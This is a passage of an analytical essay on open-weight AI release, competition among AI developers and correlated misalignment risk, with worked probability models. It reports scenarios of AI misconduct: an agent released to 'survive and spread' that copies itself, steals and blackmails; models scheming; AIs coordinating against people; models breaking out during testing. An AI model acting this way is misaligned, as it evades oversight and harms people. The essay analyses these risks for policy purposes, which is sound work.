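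If the leading developer has a working AI but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it, a one-year lead gives it time to stop and do the work. If everyone has the same algorithms, the nearest rival may be only weeks behind, and stopping would give the lead to a developer that might skip the safety work. A large lead also helps if safety measures slow the AI down. A developer far ahead could accept a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, but a developer in a close race would lose by using it. Bostrom adds that a larger group of competitors is more likely to include at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards, and less likely to agree on restraint.

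It is less clear how far this counts against open weights. Publishing a finished model closes the gap less than publishing the methods behind it, because a rival still needs data and computing power to train the next one. Close competition also doesn't require openness. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* blames the company's existence because it gave DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a credible close competitor, and because its published results made further competitors easier to create. By that reasoning, several companies with closed models are also a problem, and a rule against publishing weights would not stop them from racing.

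Bostrom himself offers some of the best replies. Outsiders may improve safety more than they improve capability, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners. And openness early on may do little harm, since the information would have spread anyway before AI became dangerous. But he notes that if a company can be open now and close later, its current openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the final product. OpenAI and Meta have both since shown how easily a company can reverse such a policy.

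Bostrom also disputed the argument that openness helps because many AIs would hold one another in check, calling it "quite problematic". He pointed out that the existence of many competing modern humans did little to help the other human species that once shared the planet. Openness may also lead developers to build on the same code, so that their systems share a flaw. If having many AIs did help, a single developer might do better to create them all and keep them evenly matched, although they would then probably be even more alike. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hoped that humans could survive among powerful AIs by joining coalitions, as small states do. Bostrom had already considered that comparison, using seventeenth-century Europe as the example, and thought it an unattractive prospect for the small states.

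Spreading AI across companies could also balance power among them without balancing power between people and AI systems. If most AI systems ended up with goals that conflicted with people's, and could coordinate, their combined numbers and resources would matter more than how many firms owned them. Rival companies would each be relying on a system that was working with the other AI systems against people. But systems built by rivals may have nothing in common except their differences from people, which would give them little reason to cooperate. The number of owners doesn't settle whether they would.

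### The unilateralist's curse

Many independent decisions can go badly even when nobody is careless or malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member wants what is best for everyone and can act alone on behalf of all. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought that a few "could do little harm", did so in 1859, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

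In their model, a step has a true value *V*, which is negative if the step does harm. Each of *N* people estimates the value with some random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one person wrongly decides to act is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

and the chance that at least one of the *N* does so is

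*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If a harmful step has *V* = −1 and people's errors in judging it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone will wrongly take it about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person takes it rises to about 50% with four people, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. Large groups remain risky even when the step is plainly worse. At *V* = −2, a single person errs only 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of a hundred people acts is 90%.

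This is the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a large group's majority verdict tends to be right if each member is right more often than not. Bostrom and his co-authors point out the connection. As a group grows, its average opinion of an action becomes more accurate, but its most favorable opinion becomes more extreme. When anyone can act alone, the person with the most favorable opinion determines whether the action happens. Altman's remark that most humans are good is about the average, so it doesn't address this problem.

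For AI, *N* depends on which decision is being made. Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, so few could publish one. Once an organisation publishes its model, anyone who can obtain enough hardware can decide to remove the model's safeguards or let it run unattended, so one publisher's decision greatly increases the number of people whose mistakes matter.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could hold a vote, defer to an existing institution, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, where the action's true value is as likely to be good as bad, the estimated value needed to justify acting rises from zero for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

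A sensible person might allow for this problem without being told. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, considers several scientists who each decide whether to publish a risky paper. It argues that one scientist's decision matters only if all the others stay silent, and that their silence suggests they saw something wrong with publishing. Suppose there are five scientists, each with a private impression that is right 75% of the time, and all would simply follow those impressions. If only one of them favors publishing, that scientist should put the chance that publishing is good at under 4%.

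But if everyone reasons like this and always stays silent, nobody can learn anything from the others' silence. The stable outcome is that each enthusiast publishes only some of the time. With fifteen scientists of the same accuracy, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, an enthusiast publishes about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper then falls from 99% to about 43%, a large improvement but still high for something irreversible. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

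The historical objection is harder to answer. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted without permission, such as the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, have done far more good than harm, and that society already discourages them enough. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this, writing that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have made history better, although successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. Even the critical essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it argues people already understand the dangers. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a given model is more like heliocentrism or more like weapons technology, which the curse doesn't determine.

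The unilateralist's curse can also lead to too much restriction, because the same mathematics applies when any one of several parties can block something good, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If every government could veto any release, the most fearful one would decide for all, and useful models would be withheld too often.

### People who would let an AI loose on purpose

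In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, sets out a case that begins with someone who does want to cause harm. He reasons from the premise that brains are biological machines, so other machines could in principle match them. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon do better, because it could copy itself, pool what its copies learned and read far more than anyone can. Engineers know how to train systems to pursue goals, but nobody knows how to guarantee that those goals include human wellbeing. He concludes that once people understand how to build a superintelligent AI, somebody could build a catastrophic one.

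Bengio thinks the quickest route to a rogue AI is for someone to build one deliberately. A few people already want to kill on a huge scale, out of hatred, delusion or a sense of injustice, but most of them lack the means. If the recipe for a rogue AI were publicly available, "one or a few genocidal humans" would be enough. He worries less about nuclear weapons, because they take a great deal of money and expertise and each bomb destroys only one area.

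Bengio was thinking about a recipe for building an AI, but a recipe for today's best models would be of little use to anyone without a large data centre. Published weights come closer to what he feared, because the developer has already paid for the training. He also expected hackers to give their own instructions to open pre-trained models, although he thought the models of 2023 were too weak for the worst uses.

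LeCun answers that the people opposing a bad actor are more numerous and have better AIs. This is a fairly strong argument if the threat is a lone fanatic with an older open model. It is weaker if that model can design a pathogen, because even a stronger AI can't easily counter a pathogen after its release.

Bengio also describes how rogue AI could arise by accident. Armies and companies under competitive pressure will give their systems more autonomy because autonomous systems perform better, and a system with a harmless-sounding goal may choose a disastrous way of reaching it. This can happen in any ambitious organisation, whether or not it publishes anything.

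### Limiting proliferation while keeping rivals

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turned these worries into advice for governments. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They start with the offence-defence balance. They argue that people should spread a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and that governments should limit it if it helps attackers more and the harm could grow into a catastrophe. They leave open to debate what to do when attackers gain but the harm stays local.

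They think AI favours attackers in biology, where cures lag behind new pathogens, and in essential infrastructure. Power grids and water systems often run software that goes unpatched for years, because operators can't interrupt the service or the supplier has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can resist attacks much better. Their disagreement with Zuckerberg is therefore narrower than it looks, since his hope that AI will find and repair weaknesses could hold for browsers even if it fails for water systems.

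They are blunter about rogue AI, writing that it takes only one person to release a capable agent without safeguards and tell it to "survive and spread". The agent might copy itself across scattered data centres, steal money as North Korea's hackers do, and blackmail people in its way. In their most extreme scenario, it takes over humanoid robots and uses them to release bioweapons. Their one real example, an agent called ChaosGPT that somebody instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing. Every step would also have to succeed against people trying to prevent it. The argument shows how one system could be enough, but not how capable that system would have to be.

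They want states to agree to bar the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist. They think releasing such a model publicly could be a much greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because a terrorist is far more likely than a superpower to make a bioweapon. By early 2025, they report, some systems without the relevant safeguards had already beaten experts on numerous virology tests. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, such a ban could now block many releases, unless developers found a way to keep expert virology knowledge out of their models.

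Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a standoff in which several powers can each disable another's most dangerous AI project, an approach they call the Multipolar Strategy. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage it. They therefore accept a balance of power among a few states, but not one among everybody. This distinction is reasonable because states can threaten each other's territory, data centres and populations, while a terrorist, or an AI running on rented machines in a dozen countries, has much less to lose.

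### Losing control without a single culprit

Unlike the first line of argument, the second doesn't require any particular system to get loose. It directly challenges the hope that competition among AIs will protect people.

Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that evolution applies to AI, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument. Natural selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its features, and spreads at different rates because of them. AI systems meet these conditions because companies try out many of them, copy and adapt the ones that do well, and drop the rest. Selection then tends to favour what the overview calls selfish traits, which expand AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI can have such a trait without intending to gain influence, and people may welcome it, as when an AI helps engineers build successors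 that are more intelligent and harder to understand.

Bengio adds that thousands or millions of people make small changes to code and instructions and share what works. He expects this process to favour systems that act more independently. Publishing a model's weights increases the variety of systems, because anyone can make a new version and nobody can recall a bad one. But a few closed developers competing hard would also create selection pressure.

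One reply is that people select which AI systems spread, much as breeders turned wolves into dogs, so customers who want obedient assistants should get them. This is roughly Zuckerberg's case for mass adoption. But customers can select for traits they can see, such as price and speed, much better than for how an agent would behave with more power than it has now. Breeders also keep their animals confined. If a version of an AI system ever learned to copy and fund itself, customers would no longer be choosing it, and whatever traits helped it persist would spread.

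Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, described a fuller scenario in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies buy management software that works so well that firms fall behind unless they hand most decisions over to it. Automated firms begin trading mainly with one another because they negotiate faster, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from human businesses. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove harm in court. Countries that regulate the web lose business to those that don't. By the time people agree that the firms are pursuing something other than human welfare, people depend on the firms too much to shut them down, and the firms gradually use up the land, water and air that people need.

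Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Shutting down one bad AI or one bad company would likewise do little to change the outcome. He therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align individual systems.

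The best objection to Critch's story is that it leaves out firms whose AI really serves their shareholders. Such a firm could automate just as thoroughly, trade just as fast and earn just as much, and its owners would presumably want breathable air. If such firms can keep up, competition alone doesn't dispossess anybody. The story depends partly on an assumption about alignment, since Critch describes the firms' true objectives as opaque products of training that nobody chose. Even without that assumption, a problem familiar from pollution remains. Each firm can serve its own shareholders faithfully while together they ruin something that no one owns, and people who own no shares have no firm looking after them. Governments have dealt with problems like that before, though usually more slowly than these firms would move.

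If the objection is right, preserving competition is safe as long as the systems are aligned, and Critch's worry reduces to the ordinary worry about misalignment. Otherwise, a ban on publishing weights would not be enough, because the pressure comes from rivalry, which affects companies that keep their weights private as much as anyone.

### The charge that restriction concentrates power

Supporters of open models answer nearly all of these arguments by saying that somebody has to do the restricting. LeCun, in a passage quoted by the Georgetown research centre CSET, says the dangers of a few proprietary systems controlling what everyone sees are "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open ones. Some people who don't want to publish everything share the worry. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers were divided, and thought many people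 were right to fear concentrating the power to create human-level AI and choose its values.

Alexander largely dismissed this in 2015. He argued that governments break up companies that grow too powerful, and that even a bad ruler is better than extinction. By 2026 he had more sympathy, and wrote that open weights might decide whether people enter the AI age as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Bostrom granted from the start that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future. He still judged its overall political effects negative, because a world with many independent powers may be unable to coordinate if a new technology favours destruction. The coordination he has in mind needn't be a dictatorship, since many people's wishes could shape it, but he doesn't explain how to ensure that they would.

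Bengio rejects the most drastic measure some people have considered for preventing rogue AI, a world government that watches every citizen second by second. He thinks it would fail even at preventing rogue AI, because a government with a monopoly on powerful AI would focus on staying in power.

The charge contains two claims that call for different answers. One is that concentrated power is bad in itself. That harm has to be weighed against a lower risk of rogue AI, and people will weigh the two differently. The other is that concentration might also raise the risk of rogue AI, because a model could go wrong inside one of a few secretive companies where outsiders can't detect it, as the signers of the July 2026 letter warned.

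Much depends on how far the restriction goes. A rule against publishing the weights of the few most dangerous models would leave several rival developers in business, and governments could require them to admit outside inspectors. The rule is also easy to enforce while only a few companies can train such models. If training became a hundred times cheaper, the rule would have to cover thousands of organisations, and enforcing it would begin to require the kind of surveillance that Bengio warns about.

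## Positions in between: a lead for careful developers and release by tested risk

Many people in this debate would allow the open release of some models' weights but not all. Several of their proposals depend on the capability lag. If open models trail closed ones by some months, problems should show up in closed models first, which would leave time to respond.

### Tolerating open weights while they trail

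Scott Alexander's neutrality on open weights in *Open Questions On Open Weights* assumes that open-weight models will stay about six months behind. Measurements roughly match that figure. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking skills, as Hedlin notes.

Alexander's reasons for not seeking a ban now are partly political. He thinks governments act only after a disaster, and cites the September 11 attacks, COVID and the attack on Hugging Face. He also thinks supporters of open weights are powerful and sure of their cause, so a campaign for a pre-emptive ban would use up the AI safety movement's influence and still fail. He would rather state his prediction, wait for the first small disaster to convince people, and save that influence for superintelligent AI. Someone who agreed with him about every danger could still favor seeking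 a ban now if they thought it could succeed.

Alexander tests his view on biology, the hardest case for waiting, and finds the record fairly reassuring. On Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, the median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups and individuals is zero, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale to mass killing. He therefore expects AI's first contribution to be something like an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one, and he thinks that would be warning enough. He concedes that the warning may never come if nobody attempts an attack after AI can double an attacker's effectiveness but before it can multiply that effectiveness by a thousand.

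An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If AI's boost to an attacker doubles every two months, going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or 18 months. If people attempt AI-assisted attacks at random about once a year, there is a 22% chance that nobody tries one in that time. But an attack near the end of those 18 months would itself be a catastrophe, so a useful warning has to come earlier, say in the first eight months, while AI makes an attacker at most 32 times as effective. The chance of no attempt in those eight months is about 51%.

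Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. At four attempts a year, the chance of no early warning falls to about 7%. His plan therefore works tolerably well if AI leads many incompetent people to attempt attacks, but badly if it mostly helps a few patient attackers. The plan also requires investigators to find out that the attacker used AI. He adds that hacking alone may alarm governments enough to act. But the July attack came from a closed developer's models, so it gave governments little reason to restrict open ones.

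Alexander's rule is to push for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. By that rule, he should change his mind if a single open-model release turned novices into dangerous biologists, or if the lag shrank to a few weeks. He would be surprised if defenders prevented even the small disasters, but he thinks the benefits of open weights are large enough that defenders should get the chance to try.

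### Whether loss of control is mainly a danger inside the laboratories

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, begins with conversations its author had in August 2024 while visiting Constellation, a research centre where many people work on keeping AI under control. The author asked several of them whether open models were also a major source of risk. Most were much less worried about open models than about models inside the leading laboratories. They reasoned that the laboratories' models were more capable and so would show dangerous behaviour first. In the post's reconstruction of this view, the laboratories would then stop publishing weights, or be forced to, before open models caught up.

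The author sees four problems with this:

1. **Silence.** A laboratory that found something alarming might not report it. Anthropic's policy, probably the strongest at the time, promised only summaries of its evaluations, and only for models it had deployed.
2. **No agreed threshold.** When experiments in 2024 showed models scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of their own, researchers disagreed about whether it mattered and senior policymakers barely reacted.
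3. **Holdouts.** Some developers are committed to openness on principle and might keep publishing whatever the others found. One such developer is enough, because one powerful open model exposes the world to roughly the same risk as ten.
4. **No commitment from governments.** SB 1047, a California bill whose provisions on open models the author considers relatively modest, met a massive backlash from the industry.

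The author does not call for a ban and doubts that one could work in time. A ban would have to apply worldwide, and governments would have to agree on it in less than a year or so, before open models caught up.

The events of 2026 support the researchers' view of where trouble starts, since the models that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. The response was less encouraging. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had published an account of the break-in. Meta resumed publishing weights the following month, and the officials in Washington who wanted to restrict open models talked mostly about China and distillation. Perhaps the attack was not serious enough to make anyone stop, but nobody has said what would be, which is the second problem on the list.

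One commenter on the post, who researches how developers can reduce the risk from misaligned models, agreed that some developers may be careless. But they thought the world would still be better off if other developers, preferably the more powerful ones, had aligned or controlled their models. Those models could defend against the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources and in research.

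This is a more modest version of the argument that many AIs can hold a rogue one in check. It requires the strongest systems to be safe, but not most systems. Even the strongest needn't share human values, as long as their developers limit and watch them closely enough to prevent them from doing much harm if their goals are bad. The argument works best against a rogue system that has to grow, because an AI trying to earn money on rented machines would face better-equipped rivals in every market. It works less well against a system that only has to explain to someone how to make a pathogen. Another commenter similarly says that open weights give a weak actor the model but not the computing power to run it on a large scale, and that producing instructions for a weapon takes hardly any computing power.

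danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, puts even more of the danger inside the laboratories. The author, who works at a company that serves open-weight models, thinks the urgent threat is recursive self-improvement at the frontier. Current open models aren't capable enough to start that process, and developers behind the frontier lack the computing power to use them for it. The leading laboratories' internal models are far ahead, and the gap is probably widening. danielms therefore wants governments to stop frontier development, which would not require a ban on open weights.

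That may be right about the immediate problem, but if the leaders stopped and everyone else continued, open models would catch up within months. A halt would therefore have to stop open-weight developers at the same level of capability. Both danielms and the researchers at Constellation rely on self-improvement being out of reach for people outside the big laboratories, so evidence that a downloaded model could do useful AI research on modest hardware would weaken both arguments. One commenter on the 2025 post proposed publishing no model that could carry out AI research "in the wild".

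### What a lead is for

A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander started a long argument about this by criticising a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under SURA, people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave at once and tell governments and the press why. Alexander wanted to preserve an alternative he called plan C. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies most concerned about alignment widen their lead as much as they can, then pause together when AI is about to become dangerous. They work on making one AI safe and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

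Buterin objects with an argument that Alexander once made popular. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander urged people to prefer methods, such as reasoned debate, that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Racing ahead is not such a method, since every company can believe "we are the good guys". Buterin thinks plan C is in practice the same as a nationalist call for America to win the race. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments. His second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree on one.

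A company could also pause first and see who follows. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a version in which one laboratory stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if the others carry on. The laboratory would lose some of its lead but not all of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep building something that might kill everyone.

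Decker (2026) makes the economic case for a lead in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize. He argues that precautions such as closer monitoring or delay are expensive, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, so he considers waiting to pause much less risky than Mowshowitz does.

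A developer that publishes near-frontier models is a problem for supporters of plan C even if no criminal ever downloads them, because it is a rival that may not join the pause and other companies can build on what it publishes. The plan also depends on how the leading companies behave. If a company with a comfortable lead stopped training for several months to work on safety, Buterin would have less reason to distrust the plan. Its supporters ought to give it up if companies kept using each lead to start the next model sooner.

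### Release decided by testing

By late July 2026, Anthropic was the most prominent company that had not signed the industry letter supporting open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement on the company's website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

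Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second fear is that powerful models will help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may carry more of these risks because developers give up control of them. But forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce these risks, since legitimate businesses are not the likely culprits.

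He asks for three measures instead: tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, and would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because they threaten China too.

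Amodei accepts much of the industry letter, including its claims that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He rejects the assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, and wants tests to settle the question. Alexander noticed that this may concede little, because Amodei supports open models without dangerous capabilities, and the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

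Critics think the position suits Anthropic's business too well, since the company sells access to closed models and has never released an open one. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt argues that if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. Mandatory tests could also become an expensive formality that only large companies can afford.

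Masnick is right that testing makes the distillation measure redundant for any single model. But distillation also affects how soon open models catch up, so anyone who relies on open models' lag has a safety reason to limit distillation. Amodei's argument for the measure is mostly about China's government, which testing by American regulators would hardly constrain. He would spare less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, the cost of tests, while Anthropic's Claude models would have to pass like any others. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else design and run the tests, but it has no bearing on whether they are needed.

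The same test would still be harder for an open model to pass. A closed model can pass with its filters on, because its developer can keep them on. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* treats whether they survive hostile fine-tuning as the test that matters for open release. The proposal sorts systems into tiers, partly by capability and autonomy, and a harmless stated purpose can't move a system into a less restricted tier. A highly autonomous model sold for teaching children would face the same conditions as any other model with that much autonomy.

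Someone also has to decide what counts as passing a safety test. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes and other experts to set the thresholds, and a model's openness to depend on its demonstrated safety. When they wrote, one company could freely publish a kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed.

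Tse and colleagues propose a relative standard, with the most intensive testing and outside audits for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter checks for one well below. They reason that a model adds little risk if people can already get the same abilities easily elsewhere. This is sensible for abilities that really are available elsewhere. But if a closed model can design a pathogen and its provider blocks such requests, an open model with the same ability adds a great deal of risk. A relative standard can also become looser over time, because each open release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, and if closed models advance far enough, a model well below them may still be very dangerous. Amodei's tests would avoid this if they used fixed thresholds for dangerous abilities.

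Even a good test's results can become outdated after a model is released. A commenter on the 2025 post cites a large Llama model that Meta published in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers released about a thousand samples of step-by-step reasoning, which anyone could then use to cheaply train the old model to reason in the same way. No test in July 2024 could have measured what that training would add. Tse and colleagues accept that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later, and they propose explicit triggers for further evaluation. People could learn of new dangers from those evaluations, but they couldn't recall the model. Regulators would therefore need to leave a safety margin for improvements that nobody has invented yet.

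Tests before release also come too late for a model that breaks out while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's did in July. Amodei partly addressed this on 12 September, when he committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Gold (2026) notes in *An open letter to Dario* that Sam Altman agreed within hours.

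Supporters of testing have said more clearly than most what would change their minds. An open model that stayed safe after skilled people spent months trying to retrain it would weaken Amodei's worry, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training that might help produce one. Stronger defences should also make release easier to justify. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post that asks developers to work out and disclose the threats a model enables before they release it, observes that today's weights may be harmless in a future with far better AI to protect people. On that view, a model that fails the test this year might pass unchanged in five years.

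### Several developers, with no published weights

If strict tests kept the strongest models closed, the world would still have several rival developers. Their separately trained models, similar in strength, could be set against a rogue one, which is part of what supporters of diffusion want. Opponents would also get part of what they want, because every model would still have an off-switch and a handful of companies can negotiate a pause more easily than thousands of operators can.

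The arrangement conflicts with keeping a lead. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a system 180 days behind that needs 3 days to prepare a defence survives only if the leader's attack takes more than 183 days to prepare. In Alexander's argument, a six-month lead gives time to prepare for dangerous open models, but by that reasoning it would also leave those models poorly placed to stop a rogue system at the frontier. Only rivals days or weeks behind could do that, and they would leave a careful leader little time to pause unless all of them paused together.

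There may also be too few developers to avoid dependence on them. *Open-weight AI* (2026), a World Economic Forum paper written by an employee of the AI company Reflection who argues for open models, reports that three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of hosted models in live systems. Yet even three developers may be enough to make a reckless decision likely. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, there was a 50% chance that at least one of four people acting independently would take a harmful step.

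Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries about how controlling frontier AI affects the companies that do it. He describes how Anthropic changed a model's behavior without telling users, then reversed course after researchers complained. He objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. Inspectors and legal rights of access could limit that power, but defenders outside the companies would still depend on those companies in an emergency, as Hugging Face did until it turned to an open model.

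Gold, at the opposite extreme, would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He argues that this would slow development, presumably because a company would earn less from a model that its competitors could also sell. The rule would end the lag between public closed models and open ones, which Alexander counts on for warning time. Because purely internal models would be exempt, companies would also be tempted to keep their best models for themselves, where outsiders could learn least about them.

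People who favour several closed developers should reconsider if defenders keep losing access during emergencies, or if the number of serious developers falls to one or two. They would have even more reason to do so if the rival models turned out to have the same flaws, because a second company's model is of little use against a rogue system if it is likely to fail in the same way.

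## Why the answer depends on whether failures are independent or shared

Suppose that one company builds advanced AI and its model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. Nobody knows the real figure, so this one is only illustrative. Now suppose that five companies each build a model with the same 10% chance. Whether five models are safer than one depends on how many have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, and on whether they tend to go wrong separately or together.

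### Five independent models

Call the chance that any one model is misaligned *p* and the number of models *n*. Each model is sound with probability 1 − *p*. If failures are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all *n* models are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is misaligned is the remainder,

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

and the chance that all of them are misaligned is

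*p*ⁿ.

With *p* at 10% and five models, the chance of at least one misaligned model is 41%, and the chance that all five are misaligned is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. With one model, both figures are 10%.

Replacing one company with five therefore quadruples the risk if a single rogue system could cause a catastrophe, but almost eliminates it if any sound system could contain the others. Both calculations are correct given their assumptions. Opponents of wide release tend to rely on the first formula, which Bostrom and colleagues also use for the unilateralist's curse, while supporters rely on the second, usually without writing it down.

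### Adding a common cause

Engineers have known for decades that multiplying failure probabilities can be badly misleading when failures share a cause. A plant may have two pressure sensors so that one still works if the other breaks. But if both sensors draw from the same pipe connection, a clog will disable both, and a technician who miscalibrates one may well miscalibrate the other. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the model that industry probably uses most, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model divides each part's failures into independent failures and those with a shared cause. The shared fraction is called the beta factor, β.

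Suppose β is 20% for the five AI models, and each still has a 10% chance of being misaligned. There is then a 2% chance that a shared cause makes all five misaligned. In the other 98% of cases, each model can still go wrong independently, with a probability *q* that brings its total to 10%:

0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.10, which gives *q* ≈ 8.2%.

The chance that all five are misaligned is

0.02 + 0.98*q*⁵ ≈ 2%,

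and the chance that at least one is misaligned is

1 − 0.98(1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 36%.

The chance that all five fail is now about 2,000 times what it was, although each model is as reliable as before and four-fifths of its failures still have causes unique to it. Nobody could detect this increase by testing only one company's model. The chance of at least one failure has fallen from 41% to 36%, because some failures now coincide. If every failure came from a cause shared by all the models, the chance that all fail and the chance that at least one fails would both be 10%, however many models there were.

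Going from five models to fifty raises the chance of at least one failure from 36% to 99%, but the chance that all fail stays at 2% because a shared cause can still make them all fail together. After the first few models, adding another reduces the risk of total failure only if the shared cause doesn't affect that model.

Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives β values between 0.5% and 10% for industrial safety equipment. They also note complaints that the checklist's scores seem arbitrary. Nobody has an equivalent figure for misalignment, but even a β of 1% would make the chance that all five models fail about 0.1%, a hundred times what it would be if their failures were independent.

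### Sharing a difficulty rather than a defect

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables everything at once, but many shared causes only make each failure more likely. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies AI agents that vote on proposals while a hidden common factor influences all of them. When a bad proposal needs unanimous approval, any positive correlation between the agents' errors raises the chance that they all wrongly approve it above *p*ⁿ, and a stronger correlation raises it further.

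This matters because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Someone might put the chance that a model is misaligned at 10% because they expect one project in ten to make a mistake, or because they think today's methods probably work but have a one-in-ten chance of being mostly useless. In the second case, suppose each model has a 90% chance of being misaligned if the methods are mostly useless, and about a 1% chance otherwise. The average is still about 10%, but the chance that all five models are misaligned is now about 6%. Even if no bug spreads from one company to another, the companies are all attempting the same problem, and it may be too hard for all of them.

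Anyone who says each model is 90% likely to be safe therefore needs to explain where the other 10% comes from before multiplying the probabilities. If most of it is doubt about whether anyone's methods work, having five companies gives much less protection than the formula for independent failures suggests.

Comparing models two at a time doesn't fully determine how often they all fail together. For example, three models might each fail 10% of the time, with any two failing together 1% of the time, as if they were independent. All three could still fail together anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time, whereas full independence would make it 0.1%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and finds that 67 real models all missed the same mathematics problems more often than their pairwise correlations predicted.

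### How many failures a catastrophe takes

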